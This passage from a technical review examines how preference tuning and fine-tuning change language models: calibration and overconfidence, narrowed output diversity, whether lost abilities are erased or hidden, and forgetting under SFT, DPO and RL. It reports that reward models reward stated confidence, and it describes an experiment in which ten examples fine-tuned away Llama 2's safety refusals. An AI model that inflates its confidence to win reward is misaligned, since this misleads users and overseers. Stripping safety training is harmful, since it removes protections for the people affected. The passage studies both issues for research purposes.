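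Human preferences produce the same effect in a more extreme form. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, blame "preference collapse", in which a model favours one answer more strongly than people do. The DPO formula shows how this can happen. If 70% of people prefer A to B, the Bradley–Terry model sets the difference in reward to $\log(0.7/0.3)$. If the reference model considers A and B equally likely, the optimal policy has

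$$\frac{\pi^*(A)}{\pi^*(B)}=\left(\frac{0.7}{0.3}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With $\beta=1$ the odds match the vote, but with the more typical $\beta=0.1$ they are about 4,800 to 1. Xiao and colleagues argue that this collapse extends to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly all its probability on one letter whether or not that answer is correct.

Reward models also favour confident wording. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) added a random confidence score, either high (7 to 10) or low (0 to 3), to identical answers. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the high score, even when the original dataset had marked the answer as worse. A model trained with such a reward can therefore get a higher reward by claiming to be sure.

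Scoring that gives no credit for "I don't know" adds to the problem. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite an argument by Kalai and colleagues that most benchmarks give zero for both abstaining and answering wrongly, so a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average, while abstaining scores nothing. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would raise the expected score only above 50% confidence. This incentive applies most directly to reinforcement learning on checkable answers, where the reward is often 1 or 0. Human raters can reward an admission of uncertainty, as OpenAI's contractors seem to have done with InstructGPT.

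### Exceptions and remedies

Training on a reward model doesn't have to damage calibration. In *SuperHF*, Mukobi, Chatain and colleagues (2023) sampled a batch of answers to each prompt and fine-tuned the model, with a KL penalty, to imitate the answer the reward model scored highest. They measured calibration error on MMLU as the mean squared gap between confidence and accuracy across ten bins. The instruction-tuned 7-billion-parameter model they started from had an error of 0.0081. Ordinary RLHF raised the error to 0.0102, while SuperHF lowered it to 0.0050. The typical gap was therefore about 9 percentage points for the starting model, 10 after RLHF and 7 after SuperHF.

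Both methods improved calibration when they started from the base model, LLaMA, whose calibration error was larger, at 0.0212. This is weak evidence about RLHF, because RLHF hardly raised the reward in this setting and may not have changed the model much. Mukobi and colleagues speculate that SuperHF did better because it imitates whole answers with the same kind of loss as pretraining. The form of its KL penalty may also matter. RLHF averages the penalty over answers from the new model, while SuperHF averages it over text from the original one, which makes SuperHF's penalty large if the new model almost stops producing something that the original often produced.

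Leng and colleagues tried to correct the reward instead. Their first method, PPO-M, retrains the reward model to prefer high stated confidence on good answers and low stated confidence on bad ones. The second, PPO-C, leaves the reward model alone and changes the reward to

$$r=\hat r+2\,(\hat r-\bar r)(s-0.5)$$

where $\hat r$ is the score of the answer without its confidence statement, $\bar r$ is a running average of past scores, and $s$ is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. An answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 if the model reports 90% confidence and loses 0.8 if it reports 10%. For an answer one point below average, the signs are reversed.

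These are the results for Llama 3 8B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, when the model answered without writing out its reasoning:

| Training | ECE (points) | AUROC | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 20.8 | 0.59 | 71.8 |
| Ordinary PPO | 17.3 | 0.58 | 76.4 |
| PPO-M | 12.1 | 0.56 | 77.1 |
| PPO-C | 4.6 | 0.58 | 77.0 |

PPO-C removed almost three quarters of the calibration error that remained after ordinary PPO, without lowering accuracy. But AUROC stayed close to 0.5, so the model's stated confidence fell without getting better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The method helped less on harder material such as school mathematics, where only about one in ten of the model's direct answers was right. There, ECE fell from 88 points with ordinary PPO to 80.

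Leng and colleagues conclude that ordinary PPO leaves models worse calibrated than SFT does, but for this model and prompt, PPO lowered ECE on four of the six tests. On CommonsenseQA, ECE fell because accuracy rose by 4.6 points while average confidence barely changed. An always-confident model gets a lower ECE whenever it answers more questions correctly, so ECE should be read alongside accuracy and average confidence.

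Methods for repairing calibration after tuning work well on questions like those used to fit them and less reliably on others. The simplest is temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores for the options by a constant before converting them to probabilities. This spreads the probabilities out without changing which option ranks first. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, found that it cut the expected calibration error (ECE) of a Tülu model from 17.8 points to 2.2 when they chose the constant using similar multiple-choice questions. When they chose it using general instruction data, the ECE rose from 17.8 to 25.1.

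Xiao and colleagues instead fine-tuned four models on 3,000 multiple-choice questions, which reduced their ECE from 14–20 points to 2–7 and slightly raised accuracy. They had chosen these models for their poor calibration, and noted that Meta's own Llama 3.1 8B did reasonably well. Jin and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, later tested this method on the same four models and got an ECE of about 24 points, even with matching training and test questions. The two studies used different training settings, and the large gap between their results suggests that the method is sensitive to them. Jin and colleagues' own method did better on unfamiliar questions but lowered one model's accuracy by 8 points. Hu and colleagues restored calibration by averaging the weights from before and after tuning.

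Some of the overconfidence depends on who appears to have written the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense showed tuned models the same answer either as their own reply or as part of the user's message, and asked how likely it was to be right. When the models gave a percentage, their confidence was 18 points higher on average if the answer was presented as their own. Presenting it as the user's lowered the expected calibration error (ECE) by a similar amount, without retraining.

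### How tuning narrows a model's answers

Within-prompt diversity is how much a model's answers to the same prompt differ, and across-prompt diversity is how much its answers to different prompts differ. A model that writes one poem whenever it is asked about the sea, and a very different one whenever it is asked about war, has no within-prompt diversity but may have plenty across prompts. Mukobi and colleagues saw across-prompt diversity fall in some of their models, which added irrelevant platitudes to every answer or claimed to work in technical support at a large company.

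The KL-penalized objective makes answers to the same prompt less varied by magnifying small differences in reward. Suppose the reference model gives three answers equal probability, and their rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.8. With $\beta=0.1$, the optimal policy gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. With $\beta=0.02$, the value used for InstructGPT, the first answer gets 99.3%. Real training usually stops before this optimum. The objective doesn't require collapse, because the three answers would stay equally likely if their rewards were equal. But a reward model almost never gives two different answers exactly the same score, and even a meaningless difference can shift most of the probability to one of them.

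Human taste can add a systematic difference. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that people prefer familiar text, so that among equally good answers they favour the one a base model would have found more likely. If this adds $\alpha\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ to the reward, the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)^{\,1+\alpha/\beta}\,\exp\!\big(r_{\text{true}}(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

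where $r_{\text{true}}$ is the reward for quality alone. With $\alpha=0.2$ and $\beta=0.1$, the exponent is 3, and two equally good jokes with probabilities of 60% and 40% move to 77% and 23%.

A KL penalty can preserve variety. Mukobi and colleagues ran SuperHF on LLaMA with and without one and measured how much pairs of answers overlapped in wording. The model trained without the penalty reached the highest reward but produced very similar answers. Adding the penalty lowered the reward slightly and kept the overlap close to the base model's.

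Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) made an early controlled comparison of SFT and RLHF in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. They trained LLaMA 7B with each method to summarize posts and follow instructions, then measured how much the answers varied in wording, in meaning and in whether they contradicted each other. RLHF greatly reduced the variety of answers to the same prompt and had a smaller, less consistent effect on variety across different prompts. But it also generalized better than SFT to unfamiliar inputs.

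In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) tested models on tasks where doing well depends partly on variety. When they asked for random numbers, tuned models picked 7 far too often. In games such as rock paper scissors, where a predictable player loses, some tuned models became almost fully predictable. Tuned models also wrote poems that were more pleasant but less original than those of base models. Models that scored higher on common benchmarks tended to do worse on these tasks.

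Models from different companies also produce similar output. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 open-ended requests from real users and studied more than 70 models. Individual models repeated themselves, and different models often gave very similar answers. When 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, most of the results were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver". The study shows how uniform finished models are, but not whether preference tuning is the cause, since the models also share much of their pretraining text and may have learned from each other's output.

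A tuned model can give more repetitive answers to a fixed prompt and still change its answer when the prompt is reworded. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared Llama 2 with its RLHF-tuned chat version on paraphrased questions and found that differences between paraphrases accounted for a larger share of the total variation in the chat model's answers than in the base model's. Sampling repeatedly from one prompt may therefore make a tuned model's answer look more stable than it is.

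### One attempt or many

For problems with a checkable answer, pass@k measures how much ground a model's varied attempts cover. It is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is right, averaged over problems. If $p_i$ is the chance of solving problem $i$ in one attempt and there are $n$ problems,

$$\text{pass@}k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

Suppose a base model has a 20% chance of solving each of ten problems. After training, it has a 90% chance of solving four of them and no chance of solving the other six.

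| | pass@1 | pass@10 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 89% |
| After training | 36% | 40% |

The trained model is better for someone who wants one answer but worse for someone who can generate ten and check them all, because it no longer solves six of the problems.

The clearest evidence of such a crossover comes from reinforcement learning on checkable answers. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models trained this way with their base models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem (pass@1), but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts, up to hundreds per problem. This is only weak evidence about preference tuning, which rewards different things. For example, Anthropic's largest code model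 still scored higher after RLHF than before it when given a hundred attempts at each problem.

Pass@k with a large $k$ can also overstate a base model's ability. If a model guesses a problem's short numerical answer correctly 1% of the time, its pass@100 on that problem is 63%, even if its reasoning is always wrong. Programming problems with thorough tests are less prone to this, because a random program will rarely pass.

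### Did users ask for less variety?

One defence of tuned models is that people prefer them. Someone who asks for the boiling point of water wants the same correct answer every time, and a base model's variety includes a lot of nonsense, so a narrower range of answers is an improvement for questions like this.

The defence is weaker for open-ended requests, because the usual way of collecting preferences can't capture a preference for variety. A rater compares two answers to one prompt and chooses the better one. If "time is a river" wins most comparisons, the reward model learns to score it higher, though no rater chose to give every user the same metaphor. The lack of variety shows only when someone asks for ten ideas, or when thousands of people ask the same question.

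Prompting can recover much of the lost variety, but only if users know to ask for it and accept longer outputs. In verbalized sampling, described in Zhang and colleagues' paper of the same name, the user asks a model for several answers with their probabilities, such as five jokes about coffee, and then picks among them. In creative writing, this increased diversity by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1 over asking directly. On a Tülu 3 model after preference tuning, it kept about two thirds of the base model's diversity, compared with about a quarter for an ordinary prompt.

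## Is the lost ability erased or only harder to bring out?

Asking Tülu 3 for several answers at once recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety, so preference tuning can't have removed all of that variety from the weights. Other losses may be similar. A model that translates French badly after tuning may have lost its knowledge of French, or it may still have that knowledge but not use it when prompted in the usual way. Psychologists similarly distinguish between what a person has stored in memory and what they can recall at a given moment.

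An ability is erased if the model's weights no longer support it. It is hidden if the weights still support it but ordinary prompts don't bring it out. The two hypotheses predict different results on four kinds of test:

| Test | If the ability is erased | If it is hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | The score stays low | The score recovers, at least partly |
| A differently worded prompt | The score stays low | Some wordings restore it |
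| Brief retraining on some of the lost material | The model learns about as slowly as one that never had the ability, and the rest stays lost | The model improves quickly, and the rest comes back too |
| Reading the model's internal activations | They contain no trace of the right answer | They contain the right answer, though the model doesn't give it |

Many lost abilities are probably partly erased and partly just harder to bring out. Enough retraining can restore any ability, even an erased one, so we can distinguish the two cases only by how quickly the ability recovers or whether material left out of the retraining also returns.

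### Examples and other wordings

If a prompt fully restores an ability that the tuned model seemed to have lost, that is good evidence that the ability was never erased, because a prompt doesn't change the weights. But examples in a prompt can make a task easier for any model, so the base model needs to be tested with the same prompt. If the gap between the two models shrinks, part of the lost ability was still there but harder to bring out.

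InstructGPT's results on this test are mixed. A few examples roughly halved the largest PPO model's performance loss on DROP, but they removed only about a seventh of it on SQuADv2 and left French translation far below GPT-3's level. The remaining loss may be erasure, or the model may still have these abilities but tend to answer in a style that a few examples don't override.

Examples in the prompt helped more in a case that did not involve preference tuning. Further pretraining on code led Qwen models to mix programs into factual answers, and Harmon and colleagues found that examples reduced the problem. They caution that their count of forgotten questions can include some whose answers the model still has but doesn't produce.

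Kotha, Springer and Raghunathan (2024) proposed an explanation in *Understanding Catastrophic Forgetting in Language Models via Implicit Inference*. As Harmon and colleagues summarize it, fine-tuning skews the model's guess about which task a prompt calls for, and doesn't erase the ability to do the task. In symbols, the probability of an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_t p(t\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,t)$$

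where $t$ ranges over the tasks the prompt could be asking for. Suppose a prompt lists some English sentences with their French translations and ends with a new English sentence. The base model treats this as a translation task with probability 90%, and translates correctly 80% of the time when it does. If it never produces the translation otherwise, it scores 72%. Suppose that tuning makes the model treat most such prompts as a request to chat about the text, so the probability of the translation task falls to 10%. The score drops to 8%, although the model translates as well as ever once it has inferred the right task.

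A researcher can test this account by taking a prompt on which the tuned model fails and rewriting it to ask for the same thing but look less like the fine-tuning data. The tuned and base models then answer both versions. If the new wording raises the inferred probability of translation to 60%, the tuned model's score rises to 48% with no change to its weights. The base model's scores show whether the new wording is simply easier. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites Kotha and colleagues' paper as evidence that a different prompt can restore lost abilities.

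An ability may remain even when no prompt brings it out. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, demonstrated this with an artificial language in which every symbol has six interchangeable spellings at each of four nested levels. They trained a small transformer on all the spellings, then fine-tuned it on text that used only three of the six. The model soon stopped producing the dropped spellings. They then gave it the first half of a sequence, with dropped spellings in about half the places where they could occur, and let it write the rest. The model still almost never used the dropped spellings, but what it wrote usually fit the first half, which required understanding them. A test that checked only whether this prompt brought the dropped spellings back would have suggested that the model had forgotten them.

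### Brief retraining

Retraining can bring out abilities that prompts can't, but it may teach them again instead of uncovering them. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* by using facts that nobody could infer from other facts. They trained a model from scratch on statements about 100,000 fictitious people, including their birthdays, universities and employers. They then trained it to answer questions about these people, and after that about 20,000 new ones.

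Within the first 150 steps of training on the new people, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. To find out whether the facts were gone, Zheng and colleagues took copies of the model from different points in training, fine-tuned each on half of the old questions for a single pass, and tested it on the other half. One invented person's birthday can't be worked out from another's, so a model that had lost the facts would have scored close to zero. The copies from the first 150 steps scored nearly 100%. Those from the end of training scored 96%, compared with about 11% for the final model without the retraining. So about 85 of the roughly 89 points the final model had lost were for facts it still held, and the other 4 may have been for facts that were erased.

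"Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models" uses the term "spurious forgetting" for cases where a model does worse on old questions but still has the knowledge to answer them. It attributes the drop to a loss of "task alignment", the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular kind of question. (This is unrelated to alignment with human preferences.) The experiment is very convincing for facts, but the model was fine-tuned on a synthetic dataset, and the retraining that restored its performance used half of the old questions, which is a lot of data.

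Their experiment on refusals provides weaker evidence. The chat version of Llama 2 7B refused all the harmful requests in AdvBench. After fine-tuning on ten examples with instructions to take on an obedient identity, it refused none. Fine-tuning on ten more examples, this time of refusals, brought its refusal rate back to about 99%. This could mean that the original safety training had survived, but a model without safety training might also learn to refuse blunt requests from ten examples. Without tests of such a model and of harmless requests, the result can't show that the old behaviour came back.

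Skills such as translation have the same difficulty, because practice on some sentences helps with others. A comparison model is therefore essential. Let $T_{\text{again}}$ be the number of steps the tuned model needs to regain a skill, and $T_{\text{new}}$ the number that a model without the skill needs to learn it. The saving is

$$S=1-\frac{T_{\text{again}}}{T_{\text{new}}}$$

If the tuned model needs 100 training steps to relearn a skill and the comparison model needs 10,000 to learn it, the saving is 99%, and most of the skill must have survived. This inference holds only if the two models are otherwise similar. A randomly initialized network also has to learn everything else about language, so comparing against one would make almost any tuned model appear to have kept the skill.

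Luo and colleagues ran this test on their artificial language, using an untrained network of the same design. If they started retraining soon after the dropped spellings had disappeared from the model's output, it relearned those at the upper three levels faster than the untrained network learned them. After very long fine-tuning, most of this advantage was gone. At the lowest level, however, the fine-tuned model was always slower than the untrained one, because it first had to undo its strong tendency to avoid the dropped spellings. Relearning also became slower over a period when the model's internal representations were still almost perfect. A low saving, or even a negative one, therefore doesn't prove erasure. (These relearning results come from a single run.)

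### Reading the model's activations

Researchers can bypass the model's output with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to predict information such as a phrase's meaning from the model's internal activations. A successful probe suggests that the information is present, but doesn't prove that the model can use it. The probe may also have learned the answer from its own training data instead of finding it in the model.

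Luo and colleagues guarded against the second problem by training their probe only on the spellings that fine-tuning had kept and testing it on the dropped ones. The probe could succeed only if the model still represented both in the same way. Its accuracy stayed close to 100% after the model stopped producing the dropped spellings, and fell only after orders of magnitude more fine-tuning. At about the same time, the model became unable to use dropped spellings in a prompt to predict what came next. So the information had remained present and usable after the model stopped producing those spellings, but it eventually disappeared.

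They explain the two speeds by how the weights move. Adam, the optimizer they used, changes each weight by about the learning rate $\eta$ at every step. Pushes in a consistent direction move a weight a distance of about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps, while random pushes partly cancel and move it only about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. The number of steps needed to move a distance $D$ is therefore about

$$t_{\text{consistent}}\approx\frac{D}{\eta},\qquad t_{\text{random}}\approx\Big(\frac{D}{\eta}\Big)^2$$

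If training updates in a consistent direction hide an ability and random drift erases it, then at triple the learning rate the ability should be hidden three times sooner and erased nine times sooner. The results at three learning rates fit this prediction well.

The gap was much shorter in natural language. Luo and colleagues trained a model with 34 million parameters on mixed English and French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model no longer wrote French well by step 100, and its internal representation of French began to deteriorate after about that point. When they added French back before then, the model recovered it immediately, but afterward it relearned French much less easily. In larger models, they found a similar gap only in limited cases, when they trained two Qwen coding models to prefer certain formatting. It is still unknown how long a hidden ability survives in a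 large assistant.

Palit and colleagues changed the model's computation to see whether the old facts came back. They found that learning new facts can shift the model's internal representations of all the old facts in the same direction. Suppose a model scores possible home towns for a person it learned about earlier as Boston 8, Denver 5 and Lisbon 4. It then learns about many new people, all from towns like Lisbon, and this adds 6 points to Lisbon's score for everyone. The model now answers Lisbon, but it still ranks Boston above Denver. Subtracting the shared shift restores the right answer.

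In a small transformer trained on invented biographies, subtracting this shift removed the sudden collapse in recall and left only a slow decline. The researchers then fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained language model, on new facts and removed the single strongest direction from the change in each weight matrix. This restored most of the old facts, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. In one case, where the new facts were the manufacturers of real products, recall of old facts had kept falling even after the model learned every new fact, which would have looked like permanent erasure without the edit.

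Recovering an ability by reversing part of the training can be misleading evidence that the ability survived, because reversing all of the training would simply restore the base model, which has the ability. Palit and colleagues checked for this by comparing their edited model with the unedited model at a point in training when it knew equally many new facts. The edit removed some of the new facts, but the edited model remembered more old facts than the unedited model did at that point. Studies that recover an ability by averaging the tuned model's weights with the base model's need the same check.

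### Tests on preference-tuned models

Most of these experiments used supervised fine-tuning (SFT). In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) also tested DPO and RLHF, measuring whether models could still adopt a viewpoint that training had discouraged. They used questions about everyday decisions with two reasonable answers, such as one that favours the individual and one that favours the group. They trained GPT-4.1 mini with DPO and Llama 3.1 with RLHF to prefer one side, and ran SFT on both models and on Gemma 4. They then explicitly told each model which side to answer from.

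All the models could do this at first, and all three methods made them worse at it. They lost more of the ability with more training steps, and with a weaker KL penalty in DPO and RLHF. When a model failed on a multiple-choice question, it gave the answer it had been trained to prefer, whichever side the prompt requested.

The researchers also checked whether the models were refusing to follow the instruction or could no longer identify the answer it called for. They showed a model the same question and asked only which answer expressed the given viewpoint. When a model failed to follow the instruction, it usually failed this easier test too, and refusal explained only a small share of the failures. The two abilities often declined at a similar rate under all three methods.

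A short retraining run suggested that the ability was only harder to bring out, even though it had looked erased. Dierking and colleagues took the final SFT versions of Llama 3.1, which scored near zero on both tests, and trained them to recognize which answer matched which viewpoint. After a small number of updates, both scores were above 90% on questions the models had not trained on, even though the retraining included no instructions to adopt a viewpoint. The models mostly kept the preferences they had learned.

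The recognition questions were worded much like the instructions, so some of the recovery may be transfer between similar prompts. The researchers retrained only SFT models, so it is unclear whether DPO and RLHF models would recover as easily. The multiple-choice format also exaggerated the early loss, because some models that no longer chose the discouraged answer could still argue for it in their own words. Further training weakened that ability too.

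### Does fine-tuning destroy and preference tuning suppress?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* takes a common view, attributing most erased abilities to repeated supervised fine-tuning and further pretraining on a specialized domain, and suppressed abilities to preference optimization. It calls this suppression the alignment tax. The guide cites no experiment for this division. Part of it is true by definition, because a permanent loss would not be an alignment tax in the guide's sense. The link to particular training stages is a hypothesis that experiments can test.

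The evidence is against erasure as a general rule. Zheng and colleagues recovered almost all the facts that seemed lost after supervised fine-tuning, and Dierking and colleagues quickly restored an ability that fine-tuning had reduced to almost nothing. The artificial-language experiment shows that fine-tuning can erase knowledge, but only after hiding it for a long time.

There is less evidence on preference tuning. The variety recovered in Tülu 3 supports the idea that tuning suppresses abilities rather than erasing them, and so does InstructGPT's result on DROP, where examples in the prompt removed half of the loss. But most of InstructGPT's loss on SQuADv2 remained, and explicit instructions became less effective in the DPO and RLHF models that Dierking and colleagues trained. The models may still have these abilities even if prompts can't bring them out. Nobody has shown this, because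 it would require a retraining test on the preference-tuned models themselves.

The guide attributes suppression to the KL penalty constraining the model's answers, and recommends lowering $\beta$ to weaken the penalty and reduce the tax. In the viewpoint experiment, however, a weaker penalty made the loss of ability worse. The penalty can therefore protect an ability as well as restrict it, though the guide's advice may still work for other abilities, such as creative writing.

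Two of the guide's diagnostic tests can give the wrong answer. The first compares the base and tuned models on the failing task. If the base model succeeds and the tuned model fails completely, the guide treats the knowledge as destroyed, but a hidden ability would produce the same result. The second measures how well the model predicts its original training text and treats a sharp decline as a sign of destruction. In the artificial language, the model almost immediately got worse at predicting text with the dropped spellings, while its representation of those spellings was still intact.

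A more plausible hypothesis is that the amount of training and the learning rate matter more than whether the method is supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A short run of either kind would then mostly hide abilities, and a long one at a high learning rate would start to erase them. Luo and colleagues support this for supervised fine-tuning and leave reinforcement learning to future work.

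### Why the difference matters

Whether the ability is erased or only harder to bring out makes little difference to most users. Someone who gets a bad translation has no reason to suspect that adding five solved examples to the prompt would have helped. Users who do know this can add examples or reword the request, but they pay for the longer prompt every time. Only people who can change the model's weights can retrain it.

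The simplest remedy depends on whether the ability is hidden or erased. If it is hidden, a better default prompt or a short round of training may be enough, and the training data doesn't have to cover everything the model seems to have lost. If it is erased, the developer has to teach it again from suitable data or return to an earlier checkpoint. A developer who misjudges the cause may discard a good model or spend weeks adjusting prompts that can't work.

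A loss can be hard to prevent even when the ability is only hidden. Zheng and colleagues raised final accuracy on the old questions from 11% to 44% by freezing the lowest layers of their model while training it on the new people. This was a larger gain than they got from the other methods they tried that used no old data. The model trained without freezing, when later retrained on half of the old questions, reached 96% on the other half.

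When a developer wants to remove an ability, such as giving instructions for a weapon, the goal is to erase it, not only to make it harder to bring out. A model that no longer gives the instructions may still contain the knowledge, and Luo and colleagues warn that suppressing a behaviour doesn't ensure that the representations behind it are gone. A developer who tests only with prompts can't tell whether fine-tuning on a few examples would bring the ability back.

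## Do some training methods lose more than others?

In recent experiments, supervised fine-tuning has usually damaged a model's old abilities more than DPO or reinforcement learning. Thede and colleagues compared instruction tuning and DPO using the same number of training examples, mix of subjects, learning rate and batch size. Averaged over *CapTrack*'s measures, scores fell by 12.7% after instruction tuning and by 2.7% after DPO. The drop after DPO was almost the same, 2.4%, in their main experiments, where DPO had about twice as many examples as instruction tuning and a fifth of its learning rate.

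Models lost less with DPO than with instruction tuning, even though they learned more. In the main experiments, DPO raised the seven models' scores on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, by an average of 4.3%, compared with 2.3% for instruction tuning. Running DPO after instruction tuning also reversed some of the losses. For example, the Llama models' loss in following instructions shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%.

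However, the quality of the example answers may explain part of the gap. A language model that compared medical answers rated those from the instruction-tuned models above those from the original models only 9% to 42% of the time. The original models may already have given better answers than the examples they were trained to imitate. Some of the 12.7% also reflects changes in style.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

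In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small open model, on mathematics, chemistry questions or software tool use. For reinforcement learning they used GRPO, an algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and makes the better ones more likely. They gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with no KL penalty. For supervised fine-tuning, they collected correct solutions from stronger models, DeepSeek R1 for mathematics and GPT-4o for chemistry.

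They measured old abilities on six tests, including MMLU, HellaSwag, IFEval and HumanEval. Comparing one run per method could have been misleading, because a higher learning rate tends to increase both learning and forgetting. They therefore trained dozens of models with different settings and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach.

Reinforcement learning improved the new skill while scores on the old tests stayed nearly level. Supervised fine-tuning reached similar scores on the new task only by losing old abilities. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even a small gain from supervised fine-tuning came with a sharp loss of old abilities. The researchers found the same pattern when they trained a 7-billion-parameter robot-control model to pick up a can in a simulator and tested whether it could still open and close drawers. On the chemistry task, supervised fine-tuning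 had the same trade-off at 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

The losses probably went beyond answer format. Shenfeld and colleagues also compared how the models internally represented Wikipedia paragraphs unrelated to the new tasks. On a scale where 1 means the relationships between paragraphs are unchanged, similarity to the original model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning.

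### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues found that forgetting depended mainly on how far training had moved the model's answers to the new task. They measured this distance as

$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_0(y\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(y\mid x)]\big]$$

where $x$ is a prompt from the new task, $\pi_0$ is the starting model and $\pi_\theta$ is the trained one. A developer can calculate this during training without testing any old abilities.

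The researchers studied the relationship between KL divergence and forgetting in a toy task small enough to repeat hundreds of times. A small network learned to recognize clothing and to label handwritten digits, with any even digit counted as a correct label for a picture of an even digit. The researchers then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. A curve based on the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever training method they used, while the total change in the weights explained only 34%. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71%.

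Many policies can be perfect at the new task, and reinforcement learning tends to find one close to the starting model. Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time, B 20% and C 20%, and both A and B are right. Keeping only the right answers leaves A at 75% and B at 25%. The KL divergence of this policy from the starting model is $\log 1.25$, or about 0.22. If the fine-tuning data always gives B as the answer, the model has to move to 100% B, which is also always right but has a divergence of $\log 5$, or about 1.61.

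Shenfeld and colleagues proved that keeping only the right answers gives the perfect policy with the smallest divergence. They also proved that reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 or 0 converges to the closest perfect policy available, under assumptions that neural networks don't generally satisfy. (The proofs measure KL in the opposite direction from the formula above, as the usual RLHF penalty does. In the toy task, that version explained 93% of the variation.)

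If forgetting depends on distance, supervised fine-tuning should also cause little forgetting when its data stays close to the model. In the toy task, the researchers calculated the correct label probabilities closest to the network's own for each picture, then fine-tuned the network on labels sampled from them. The network forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning.

### On-policy data or negative examples?

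Reinforcement learning differs from supervised fine-tuning in two main ways. It trains on answers from the current model, known as on-policy data, and it can make wrong answers less likely. Shenfeld and colleagues separated these effects on the chemistry task with four methods:

| | Learns only from right answers | Also learns from wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answers from the current model | 1–0 Reinforce | GRPO |
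| A fixed set of answers from other models | Supervised fine-tuning | SimPO |

1–0 Reinforce samples answers from the model and trains it to imitate the right ones. SimPO, a relative of DPO that has no reference model, trains on pairs of right and wrong answers.

Models trained with the two on-policy methods (top row) forgot little, far less than models trained with the two methods in the bottom row. They also reached the same accuracy with a smaller KL divergence. On-policy data therefore protected the old abilities, and learning from wrong answers made little difference.

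DPO caused little forgetting in *CapTrack*, although SimPO's result might suggest that DPO on a fixed set of pairs should cause as much as supervised fine-tuning. DPO may have caused less because it compares the model with its starting point, which SimPO does not do. Shenfeld and colleagues also used a learning rate of at least 0.00001 for SimPO, 50 times the rate that Thede and colleagues used for DPO in their main experiments. The table is therefore not enough to determine how much a model will forget in an ordinary DPO run.

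### One peak or several?

In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) reached similar conclusions with more models. They trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one of three tasks: following precise instructions, answering MMLU questions, or Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They then tested each model on the other two tasks, as well as on MATH and two safety datasets. Supervised fine-tuning used correct answers written by Llama 3.3 70B. The table shows the change in points on the task the model trained on, followed by the average change on the others.

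| Model and task | Supervised fine-tuning | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | +25.2, −27.8 | +18.4, −3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | +11.1, −38.5 | +14.6, +0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | +25.5, −36.4 | +60.4, +0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | +24.2, −5.6 | +17.0, −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, MMLU | +9.4, −14.6 | +8.4, −0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | +10.4, −29.2 | +29.2, +0.3 |

Some of these losses look like a change of habit rather than erased knowledge. On AlpacaEval, the Llama model won 41.6% of comparisons with GPT-4 before supervised fine-tuning on Countdown, a number puzzle, and none afterward. The tuned model can still write English, so it has probably started to treat every request as a Countdown problem.

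These results surprised the researchers because a standard argument predicts that reinforcement learning should cause more forgetting than supervised fine-tuning. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi^*\,\|\,\pi_\theta]$, where $\pi^*$ is the ideal policy and $\pi_\theta$ is the model. This divergence is very large if the model gives almost no probability to something the ideal policy does, so minimizing it pushes the model to cover all the ideal policy's behaviour. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes $\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi^*]$, which lets the model concentrate on one kind of good answer and drop the rest.

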